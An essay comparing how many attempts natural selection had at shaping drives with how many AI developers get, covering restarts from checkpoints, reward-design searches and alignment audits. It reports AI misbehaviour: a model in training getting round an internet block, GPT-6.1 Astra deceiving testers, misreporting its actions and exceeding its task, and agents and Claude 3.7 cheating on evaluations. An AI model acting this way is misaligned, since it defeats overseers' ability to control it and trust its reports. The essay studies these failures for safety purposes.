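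Another participant replied that each of these clues is also a learned concept, so the same difficulty applies to it. Small children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and that a dead person has not simply gone away. A fear of death also needs no special circuit, because anyone who wants something can work out that dying would prevent them from getting it. The commenter accepted that fear of death might come from other fears, but maintained that examples could attach some of those fears to concepts.

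Turner allowed that such schemes were possible but gave them only a 4 to 8 per cent chance of explaining a significant part of human mental life. He said he had already taken evolution's many tries into account. The commenter concluded that this method may work in humans but fail in a much more capable AI system, whose concepts could be unlike ours. The same examples might then pick out something that merely resembles a tree in all ten pictures.

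Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Turner's framing of the problem. Long before animals had a cortex, where Turner supposes people learn concepts, they had bodily systems that handled hunger, danger and reproduction. Evolution could connect the newer parts of the brain to these older systems through signals from inside the body. Much of what the newer parts learn helps to predict those signals. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, sets off old chemical fear responses. On this view, the concept of such a person is tied to a motive from the beginning, so genes don't need a way to locate it.

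Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older systems, but asked how anyone knew that those systems gave genes access to abstract ideas. He also could not see how they would help with love for one's family. Kulveit's account is convincing for hunger, where an empty stomach provides a signal throughout life, but less convincing for a concern with no matching bodily state.

If Kulveit is right, human drives build on control systems that selection had been adjusting for hundreds of millions of years before the roughly 100,000 generations in which the brain grew rapidly. That would raise the number of trials behind our drives, but most of those trials would have gone into measuring and controlling the body, which is a different task from attaching a motive to an abstract concept.

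Some of the disagreement is about words, since people differ on what counts as direct access and what counts as indirect influence. A commenter suggested a test that avoids this problem. If a genetic change could alter how people think about seeking power and affect nothing else, genes would have fine control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. It would be hard to show that nothing else had changed. Someone on Turner's side replied that the mechanism would still matter, because developers would want to copy it.

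For a few concrete targets, such as a mother or a source of food, evolution produced ways to tie a motive to something learned, but nobody has shown that it did so for ideas like death, fairness or status.

### Targets that were easy enough and good enough

Imprinting fits the claim that evolution produced goals that were easy enough to instil and worked well enough. Chicks follow the nearest thing with a head and a neck, which is a poor way to identify their mother. It worked because few chicks hatched next to a polecat that left them alone long enough for them to follow it.

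"Well enough" is also a low standard for any one animal. Suppose one chick in twenty attaches itself to the wrong thing and dies. A hen with broods of ten would lose a chick that way in about every second brood. Her line could still flourish, and selection might do little to correct the fault if other dangers killed far more chicks.

The opposite view is that evolution succeeded because the task is easy. Its supporters can point out that simple machinery produced motives ranging from hunger to affection in brains that learn most of what they know. Ducklings learn an abstract relation within days of hatching. Perhaps any good learner with sensible rewards will come to care about roughly the right things.

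The two readings agree about the facts and differ on how many targets are easy. Suppose 100 different motives would each help an animal to breed, but simple machinery can instil only ten of them. Selection will keep whichever of the ten turn up, and a biologist studying the animal will find only motives that work. A developer who needs one particular motive of the 100, without knowing which are easy to instil, has a one in ten chance of needing an easy one. If simple machinery could instil 90 of the 100, the biologist would still find only motives that work, but the developer's chance would be nine in ten.

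Evolution's successes therefore cannot settle how hard the developers' task is. The range of human motives is some evidence that many different motives can be instilled. But the clearest cases involve things the animal reliably encountered at the right age, or signals from its own body. There is much more reason for optimism when an AI system should care about something it can encounter repeatedly in training than when it should care about something rare or remote.

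### The lineages that lasted

Evolution looks more reliable than it was if we judge it only by the lineages that survived. Every ancestor of a living hen, back to the first animals, bred successfully, so their drives never failed badly enough to end the line. Lineages that died out because their drives served them badly have no living descendants to trace back from. Nobody can count these lineages, because fossils preserve much less evidence of an animal's drives than of its bones. Counting every extinction would overstate the number, since a change of climate or an asteroid can kill animals whose drives were excellent.

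The same thing happens within a single generation. A wild chick that follows the wrong animal will probably not live long enough to appear in a study of adult hens. Failures are easier to see in the laboratory, where mistakes are not fatal. After a short training period, chicks' scores typically range from about 100 down to about 50, so some chicks have learned nothing that the test can detect. The brief training is part of the reason, but the low scores still show how much a study of adults alone can miss.

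Evolution also had no target set in advance; selection kept whatever traits helped organisms reproduce. The post that rated the human sex drive such a success measured it against child-bearing sex, a target, chosen afterwards, that fitted the result. If the target had been "leave as many surviving children as possible", the same people with the same desires would have scored far lower.

Developers choose a goal before they train a system. If they want a system that tells the truth and get one that tells people what they like to hear, they have failed, however popular it is. A process like evolution, which keeps whatever succeeds in its surroundings, would have kept that system. Developers would therefore be at a disadvantage even if they had as many trials as evolution. The disadvantage is smaller if several different outcomes would satisfy them, or if they can choose a goal that is both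 safe and easy to train.

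## Counting the attempts AI developers get, restarts included

A large AI company could make about ten attempts a year or several billion, depending on what counts as an attempt. From smallest to largest, an attempt could be a single change to a model's weights, a small experiment, a full training run or a released model.

### From weight updates to releases

During a training run, gradient descent changes the weights after each batch of text. Companies seldom publish the number of changes for their leading models, but a run that processes 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in batches of 10 million would change the weights a million times. Each change is more like a moment of learning in an animal's life than a trial of a design, because developers learn almost nothing from it about whether the data and rewards are any good.

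Developers test data and rewards in small experiments, either training a small model or giving a large one a little extra training. The big companies don't publish how many they run, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate that only 9.6 per cent of this went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest also covered generating training data, basic research and unreleased models, so not all of it went on experiments. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

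The $5 billion figure is rough because it comes from documents OpenAI showed to investors before the year was over, and it includes a guess that research costs spread over "multiple years" covered two. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 12.3 per cent of the money (Z.ai) and 22.6 per cent (MiniMax).

Full training runs are far fewer. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run on 70,000 chips for 120 days would have taken about 200 million chip-hours and cost about $400 million at a typical rent of $2 per chip per hour. OpenAI released about a dozen models and updates in the year to March 2025, but on Epoch's assumptions only four of them were trained from scratch: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the video generator Sora Turbo. OpenAI made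 most of the others by further training GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Any full runs that it abandoned would raise the count.

Developers can release models in quick succession because many releases start from an existing model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this a "breakneck" pace.

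Computing budgets are growing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing at $9 billion for 2025. For 2026, the company has committed to about $50 billion of computing of all kinds, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. But full runs may also get more expensive, so their number need not rise with the budget.

### Which of these is like an animal's life?

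A whole training run is the closest match to one of evolution's trials. This follows from Quintin Pope's account of evolution as an outer search over learners whose learning is lost when they die. If a brain makes two updates a second, as Pope assumes, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, during which selection takes one step.

Culture let humans keep some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of it lasted beyond a generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He thinks this explains why human abilities rose so suddenly, and why AI need not repeat the jump. Developers adjust a model's weights directly, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping only a slightly better starting point.

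Pope also doubted, in 2023, that OpenAI had used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final run. The company's 2024 spending suggests a much bigger search around the final runs than that, although much of the money went to other purposes. Even so, a ratio of nine to one is far below a billion to one, so his main point holds.

If a life corresponds to a training run, the argument from numbers of tries is right that developers get very few trials. But each organism had to learn everything again, whereas developers can start the next trial from a model that has already learned its concepts.

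Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), compares evolution with AI development much as Pope does. The genome corresponds to the program that sets up training, a lifetime to the training run, and evolution at most to an automated search over a handful of settings. He finds that comparison too loose to be very useful, so he replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. She deliberately writes people's innate drives, tests them on groups in Africa 100,000 years ago, makes some adjustments and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen.

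Ev ran all her tests in the old environment, so a thousand more rounds there would have taught her little about ice cream. Byrnes accepts that developers can supervise their systems much more closely than Ev did. But he expects capable AI systems to keep finding new ideas and options, as people did, and he doubts that testing before release can give high confidence about what the systems will want once they find them.

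The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also replied to Pope, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope claims that ancient and modern humans behave differently because each person is a fresh training run on different data. Mowshowitz doesn't see why this should reassure anyone, because if it is true, the result of training depends heavily on the data and conditions, and developers will keep changing both as they build more capable systems.

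Pope answered that people often try to save the comparison by putting programmers, instead of gradient descent, in evolution's place. He thinks this fails too, because the causes that lead a programmer to choose one training method over another have little in common with those at work in natural selection. This objection applies directly to the argument from numbers of tries, which also puts developers in evolution's place. It is a good reason not to predict how AI systems will turn out from how humans did. Counting trials requires only that both processes improve their designs through failures, but Pope's objection does rule out treating a training run as equal to any fixed number of lives.

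The number of trials depends greatly on what counts as one. The table shows how many trials of each kind OpenAI could have run if it had spent the $4.5 billion that didn't go on final runs in 2024 entirely on that kind, at $2 per chip-hour. It compares these numbers with the estimated 1 billion humans and forebears who lived and bred in the past 2 million years. Retraining from a late checkpoint costs less than a full run. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the computing used for the models they started from, and the table uses 10 per cent.

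| What counts as a trial | Trials for $4.5 billion | Human lives per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of training on one chip | 4.5 billion | 0.2 |
| Retraining a model like GPT-4.5 from a late checkpoint | 110 | 9 million |
| A full run like GPT-4.5's | 11 | 90 million |

One company could have made more attempts in a single year than human evolution made in two million years if we count by the top row, but 90 million times fewer if we count by the bottom row. Neither comparison is fair, because nobody learns how to build a leading model from half-hour experiments alone, and most of the lives counted for evolution had almost no effect on later designs. If selection gains about one bit per generation regardless of population size, the better figure for evolution is the 100,000 generations in those two million years. That is about 900 generations for each late retraining and 9,000 for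 each full run, so developers are still well behind, but by a much smaller factor than in the bottom row.

### Reloading and changing one thing

Restarting makes a developer's trial much more informative than an animal's life, a difference these counts leave out. To test a new reward, developers load the same checkpoint twice, train one copy as before and the other with the new reward, and then ask both the same questions. Because the copies started out identical, any difference beyond random variation comes from the reward.

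Evolution cannot do this. A developer could bring back the antelope with the better-judged fear and the weaker heart, change only its fear, and let it meet the lion again, several times if necessary.

Developers can also stop a bad run early. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

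Restarting is expensive at full scale. Retraining a model like GPT-4.5 from the beginning costs $400 million and takes four months. If the fault lies in the last stage of training, the repair might cost between $4 million and $120 million, based on Epoch's range of 1 to 30 per cent of the full amount.

Changes can also interact, so testing them one at a time may not be enough. Testing ten changes separately takes 11 runs, including one with no changes. Testing every combination takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. At $40 million a run, that raises the cost from $440 million to about $41 billion, most of what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026.

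Developers can save computing by experimenting on small models, and for some purposes this works very well. Pope quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which says that the company could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. But predicting a test score doesn't show how a model will behave when it has options that the small one never had. For example, a small model that cannot plan a deception won't show whether a new reward encourages deception. Mowshowitz complains that people assume their conclusion when they expect alignment experiments on today's systems to settle what will work on far more general ones.

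### A flattering update

OpenAI ran into the problem of combined changes in April 2025. To update GPT-4o, it trains a base model on examples of good answers, and then with rewards from several sources. Its staff usually test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

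Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of truth or good sense.

The combined model also did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but most of their concern was about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release tests did not check for it. It decided to release the model because of the users' favourable reactions.

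The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Selection takes many generations to remove a bad variant, and it can't restore an earlier population. OpenAI could reverse its mistake so fast because it had kept the old weights. This one trial also yielded far more information than an animal's death does. OpenAI learned in some detail what had gone wrong, and it said it would add a test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

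But OpenAI learned the lesson only after it had released the model to the public, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Earlier trials of the same update had been misleading. If the harm had been slower to appear or harder to undo, keeping the old weights would have helped much less.

### Sixteen hundred half-hour attempts

Until recently, the supply of researchers limited how many small alignment experiments anyone could run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that the field has far too few people to pursue all its exciting directions. AI systems may be removing that limit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave the work to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

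The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, in small models that anyone can download. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed its own and wrote a program for it. After a check on the program, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before they tried again. They continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

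Each failure had between three and five tests. The score on a test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75 per cent, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests using the geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 81 per cent of the gap on one test and 1 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 41 per cent, but the geometric mean is only 9 per cent. They also threw out any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

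The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods on each failure, about 1,600 in all. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents, and the best method beat the untrained model on that test in all ten cases. The gains also held when they applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The agents did not succeed more where they made more attempts. They made the fewest attempts, 44, on reward hacking and closed 96 per cent of the gap. They made the most, 221, on sycophancy and closed only 26 per cent. This may be partly because agents stop when their scores level off, so they make fewer attempts on an easy problem. Still, the results show that the difficulty of the target can matter more than the number of attempts, as it seems to have done for evolution.

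Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, each given up to eight hours, proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap over several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the human proposals.

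Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans could not revise a proposal after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scores, some of them lucky. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers found, agents tried to exploit this luck by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a designer does better with 150 tries and a score after each than with one try, but only weak evidence that Claude is the better researcher.

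These attempts were also cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what an AI company needs. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could change only the training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

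Restarting from a checkpoint can produce dozens of trials in a few days, even with a large commercial model. But the audit that guided Sonnet's search also supplied the final score, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for. Some failures may appear only after a system has been working by itself for days. An agent that can try 40 methods in two days, at half an hour each, would need months if each took several days.

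### A model that OpenAI did not release

A count of releases leaves out models whose problems were found before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did in internal tests. It did not always describe its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the earlier model on two safety evaluations, though the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name them.

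GPT-6.1 had also improved in some ways. According to Mint, it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a system that persists through obstacles is more useful, but that some obstacles, such as having to ask permission, are there for a reason. Training that rewards finished work could easily encourage a system to push past both kinds of obstacle, much as the thumbs-up reward encouraged both helpfulness and flattery.

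This was a full trial, and it produced a usable result before the public had the model. The tests worked better than those for the GPT-4o update because they covered the behaviour that went wrong and OpenAI acted on the results despite the commercial cost.

In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model produces better documents and spreadsheets, but gives no test results for honesty or for staying within a task. If GPT-6.2 was a second attempt at the same product, one round of failing, correcting and trying again took just under two months, or about six rounds a year.

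### A plan built on retrying

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy built on repeated attempts to align early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. It argues that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to get such a system right by theory, so developers should concentrate on catching and correcting their mistakes.

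Developers start with a base model and train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points they audit it with many methods, including examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for its approximate cause, go back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began, change the training and try again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change the plan. They continue to monitor the model after release, and if they see a serious warning sign, they go back to look for its cause.

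As a small example, Anthropic reports that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on programming tasks. The company adjusted the later stages of training, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

The strategy rests on the hope that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model without them will very probably be aligned. The essay argues that a half-dozen good, distinct detection methods should catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of this kind. These methods help only if developers use them. In April 2025, OpenAI was well able to test GPT-4o for sycophancy, but it hadn't made such a test part of its release process.

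Anthropic acknowledges that every round selects, to some extent, for models that the tests cannot catch. The essay suggests that with excellent and varied tests, developers might go through thousands of rounds without much harm, but with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. So even where developers can afford many attempts and survive the failures, they may not be able to use them all.

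Evidence of misalignment can also be unclear, because experts have to judge whether a bad answer is a simple mistake or part of a pattern. GPT-4o's testers felt that something was off, and the company overruled them. Each restart may also mean throwing away much of an expensive training run, and the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave a developer enough time to do that.

The last limit is the system's ability. Anthropic expects both hopes to start failing with systems that reason much better than people do. Existing methods may no longer align these systems, and the systems may get past tests in ways no human tester would have thought of. According to the essay, earlier AI systems should be doing much of the safety research by then. That would give developers many more attempts, provided the earlier systems had passed their own tests honestly.

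## How many trials existing knowledge can replace

Developers could also narrow the gap by needing fewer attempts. Selection started with no information about which drives would work, but developers can study animals whose drives already work, and they have decades of experience in writing rewards. Either kind of knowledge might replace some of the trials that evolution needed.

### Copying the brain's motives

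Beren Millidge, who wrote the post on the human sex drive, suggested that developers could copy evolution's result. He thought they could reimplement the limbic system without much iteration, but he did not recommend this and said he would prefer an approach with a firmer basis in theory. He saw the sex drive mainly as an existence proof that genes, despite being a very narrow information channel, can give an animal a fairly robust drive even after years of other experience.

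A design is easier to copy if natural selection has put little information into it. On Worden's illustrative figures, everything that selection has put into the central nervous system would fit in about 1.25 megabytes. But nobody can yet read that design from the genome, so anyone copying it has to work it out from the finished brain.

Adam Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain. His essay for Asterisk explains Steven Byrnes's theory of where in the brain to look for them. Byrnes, who invented the designer Ev, divides the brain into two interacting subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and builds a model of the world over the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, controls the reflexes that an animal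 needs from birth and produces the signals that train the learning subsystem. Genes fix most of its wiring. It also has its own mostly innate visual system, which detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

Byrnes thinks that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect learned concepts to the steering subsystem, each by learning to predict one of that subsystem's signals. A baby laughs at being tickled because innate circuits detect a little danger in an otherwise safe situation. An assessor that learns to predict this laughter comes to rely on whatever learned concepts improve the prediction, so years later a joke can make the person laugh.

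If Byrnes is right, developers need to copy only the steering subsystem, since they can already build powerful learners. But the steering subsystem may well be the harder of the two. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of mouse brains by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the theory, but it also means the part developers would need to copy is the most intricate.

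Marblestone proposes mapping these circuits and comparing them between related species with different social instincts. This would be a crude version of training two copies from one checkpoint, though any two species will differ in many other ways. He wants to find out how brains instil motives such as friendliness, and doesn't think developers would have to reproduce a brain exactly.

Biologists have traced some of the circuits, including ones for loneliness and for mating in mice. They know much less about human social instincts. Byrnes suggests there are hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, but Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated. He thinks testing it would require very large mapping projects, and then probably more than a few years to get results. In five years, a company working at OpenAI's recent pace of about six rounds a year would have made about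 30 attempts without the map.

Even a faithful copy of the brain's steering might not suit an AI system. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of AGI and developers to end up building something more like a brain, with continuous learning and a steering subsystem. Marblestone accepts that if language models do reach AGI, this picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a system far more capable than people.

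Human drives also depend on other people. When a reader asked Byrnes how innate circuits could tell that someone was trying to get your attention, he answered that they don't need to, because they react to things like loud, high-pitched or nearby sounds, and people learn from experience how to trigger that reaction in others. Someone who gets no answer to "hey" says it louder, waves or pokes you. The reaction is therefore useful partly because of what other people have learned, which copying the circuit would not reproduce.

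No one would want to copy all of the evolved drives, either. Marblestone says the challenge is to get kind motives without selfish ones, so developers would have to leave some drives out. That would change the balance among the rest, and a small change in balance can matter a great deal, even for a very simple learner.

### Rewards found by exhaustive search

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward that a learner pursues from the fitness by which a designer judges the learner's whole life. For a given learner, the best reward is

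r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where h is the history of a learner trained with reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E averages over chance and over the environments in which the learner might find itself. "Argmax" picks the r that makes this average largest. Because h depends on how the learner works, a reward that is best for a brain need not be best for a machine that learns differently.

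David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved rewards in a simulation in 1991. According to Singh and colleagues, these were secondary rewards, the signals that an animal normally learns because they predict basic rewards such as food. Singh and colleagues looked for the basic rewards instead.

In their first experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step that it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each with four values between −1 and 1, one for every combination of hunger and thirst.

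Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry worked very badly. Every reward that beat the best fitness-only reward included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was only 0.04. Some of the other rewards favored avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent didn't eat often enough.

In the second experiment, the researchers hid the food in boxes, and in one version there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. They tried 54,000 rewards. The best one made opening boxes slightly attractive in itself, so the agent had learned to open them by the time the food appeared.

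A designer who knew that thirst prevents eating would have penalised thirst from the start. If the other values were easy to guess, the designer might have needed to test only 20 penalty sizes instead of 3,240 complete rewards. Those trials would still have been necessary, because knowing that thirst matters isn't enough to work out that the right penalty is 0.04.

### Rewards written by language models

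*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) brought much more knowledge to the search by having GPT-4 write the rewards. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, without the existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and the researchers trained a simulated robot with each and chose the best by its score on the task. GPT-4 then received a summary of how each part of that reward had behaved during training, and wrote 16 more. Each search had five rounds, or 80 rewards, and the researchers ran five searches per task, or 400 rewards in all.

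The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. The experts had also relied partly on trial and error. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92 per cent of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards this way.

Choosing the best of 16 candidates yields log₂16, or 4 bits, by the same calculation as for natural selection, so five rounds yield 20 bits. Even a short reward program takes thousands of bits to write down. The search did not have to settle every bit, because many different programs would have worked, but nearly everything in the winning program must still have come from what GPT-4 already knew and from the feedback it received. On a set of nine tasks, giving GPT-4 only the task scores, without the summaries, lowered the average result by 28.6 per cent. In natural selection, the next generation receives no such summary.

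Later methods try to get more from each candidate, since testing one can take hours. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, let an AI agent consult the full record of earlier attempts and decide for itself what to try next. On ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, with 128 candidates per search, the agent averaged a success rate of 91.8 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for Eureka's method with the same budget and language model. After 64 candidates, the agent had already surpassed the final results of all five rival methods.

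The older methods leave much of the information from their trials unused. Li and colleagues found that in searches organised as a tree, as in *RF-Agent* (2026), 77 per cent of candidates neither improved on the best so far nor informed any later proposal. But full records are useful only to a model that can interpret them. When the researchers used a language model without reasoning abilities, their agent gained almost nothing from the records.

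*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. All but one of the methods trained 40 robots per search. Most performed about equally well, and later rounds helped less, probably because they mostly adjusted numbers in the rewards without changing their structure. Only four of 30 refinements to the methods clearly helped. The researchers then combined a few simple ones into two new methods, which ranked first and second.

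They also measured how much the rewards resembled the benchmark's own, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards favour the same behaviour and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from three of the methods scored about 0.2, while random ones scored 0.65. Later rounds brought them no closer, so the language model had supplied most of the resemblance by the end of the first round. However, a reward's resemblance to the benchmark's did not predict how well the robot performed.

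The table gives the number of rewards tried in one search. The 2009 experiments tested each reward over many simulated lives, so the number of lives was larger.

| Search | Task | Rewards tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive (2009) | Eating and drinking on a grid | 3,240 | The best reward penalised thirst |
| Exhaustive (2009) | Finding food in boxes | 54,000 | The best reward encouraged opening boxes |
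| GPT-4 writes rewards (2023) | 29 simulated robot tasks | 80, with five searches per task | Beat human-written rewards on 83 per cent of tasks |
| Agent with full records (2026) | Ten tasks for two robot hands | 128 | 91.8 per cent average success |
| Comparison of methods (2026) | 21 simulated robot tasks | 40 | Two new methods beat the published ones |

The informed searches tried 25 to 1,350 times fewer rewards than the exhaustive ones, on much harder tasks. These ratios don't measure how many trials knowledge saved, because nobody ran both kinds of search on the same task, and Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively to survey the whole range of rewards rather than to find a good one quickly. GPT-4's knowledge also came from text that records a great many earlier trials by people.

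We also can't assume that the number of candidates needed will keep falling as models improve. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra and only four candidates. The researchers chose four to give every method in their comparison the same amount of training, so their choice isn't evidence that four are enough.

### Searching for the learning rule

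Some researchers instead use search to replace knowledge. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues searched for a rule by which an agent learns from rewards, which researchers normally design by hand. The search trains one network to compute how the agent should change, so there are no separate candidates to add to the table.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the rule outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari video games and also worked on three other sets of games it had not trained on. Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained an earlier version of the rule only in toy environments (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2020), and it still performed reasonably well on Atari. So a designer can sometimes learn from trials that take little compute and apply the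 lesson to harder ones.

This success is not typical. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that learned rules often transfer poorly, and that experiments of this kind can take thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is an AI chip made by Google). The discovered rule also covers only how the agent learns, so each game must still supply the score that the agent learns to increase.

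### When there is no score to search with

Failures were harmless in every task in the table. A simulated robot hand can drop a cup ten thousand times and use up nothing but computing time. Every task also came with a score that people had already written and that was easy to compute. Most of the searches used that score to choose between rewards, and the researchers used it to judge the results of all of them. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* calls the need for such a score a serious limitation of Eureka, which "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is". Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks don't have one.

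Even in robotics, a score can be less accurate than it looks. In the 2026 comparison of methods, two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots. Nine of the 67 robots that had learned to control a humanoid body earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward for walking or crawling, and they judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote programs that made a robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. Another robot scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram load.

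Human judgement can replace a score when people can see what matters. Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run by giving GPT-4 written comments on its gait, and most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred it to a faster runner trained on the score alone. In the 2026 comparison, the method that came second overall did not use the score during a search and relied on a model that rated images of the robot. But the researchers had used the score to choose the method's settings from 24 configurations tried on four tasks. The method still came second when they excluded those tasks, so the settings also worked on others.

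How well people can judge a robot's performance depends on the task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for robot-arm tasks but only 0.26 for humanoid tasks. Speed and force are hard to judge from a video. A model's motives are even harder to judge, because a model that tells the truth because it is honest can give the same answers as one that tells the truth because it expects someone to check.

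The largest ratio in the table, 1,350, therefore doesn't show that developers are already ahead of evolution, even though it exceeds the 900 generations that evolution had for each late retraining of a model like GPT-4.5. The ratio comes from tasks where a designer can try 40 rewards and know fairly well which worked best. A designer who wants a model to stay honest when nobody is checking can also write 40 rewards and train 40 models, and knowledge will make those 40 much better than random ones. But without a reliable test of the model's motive, the designer may pick the wrong model.

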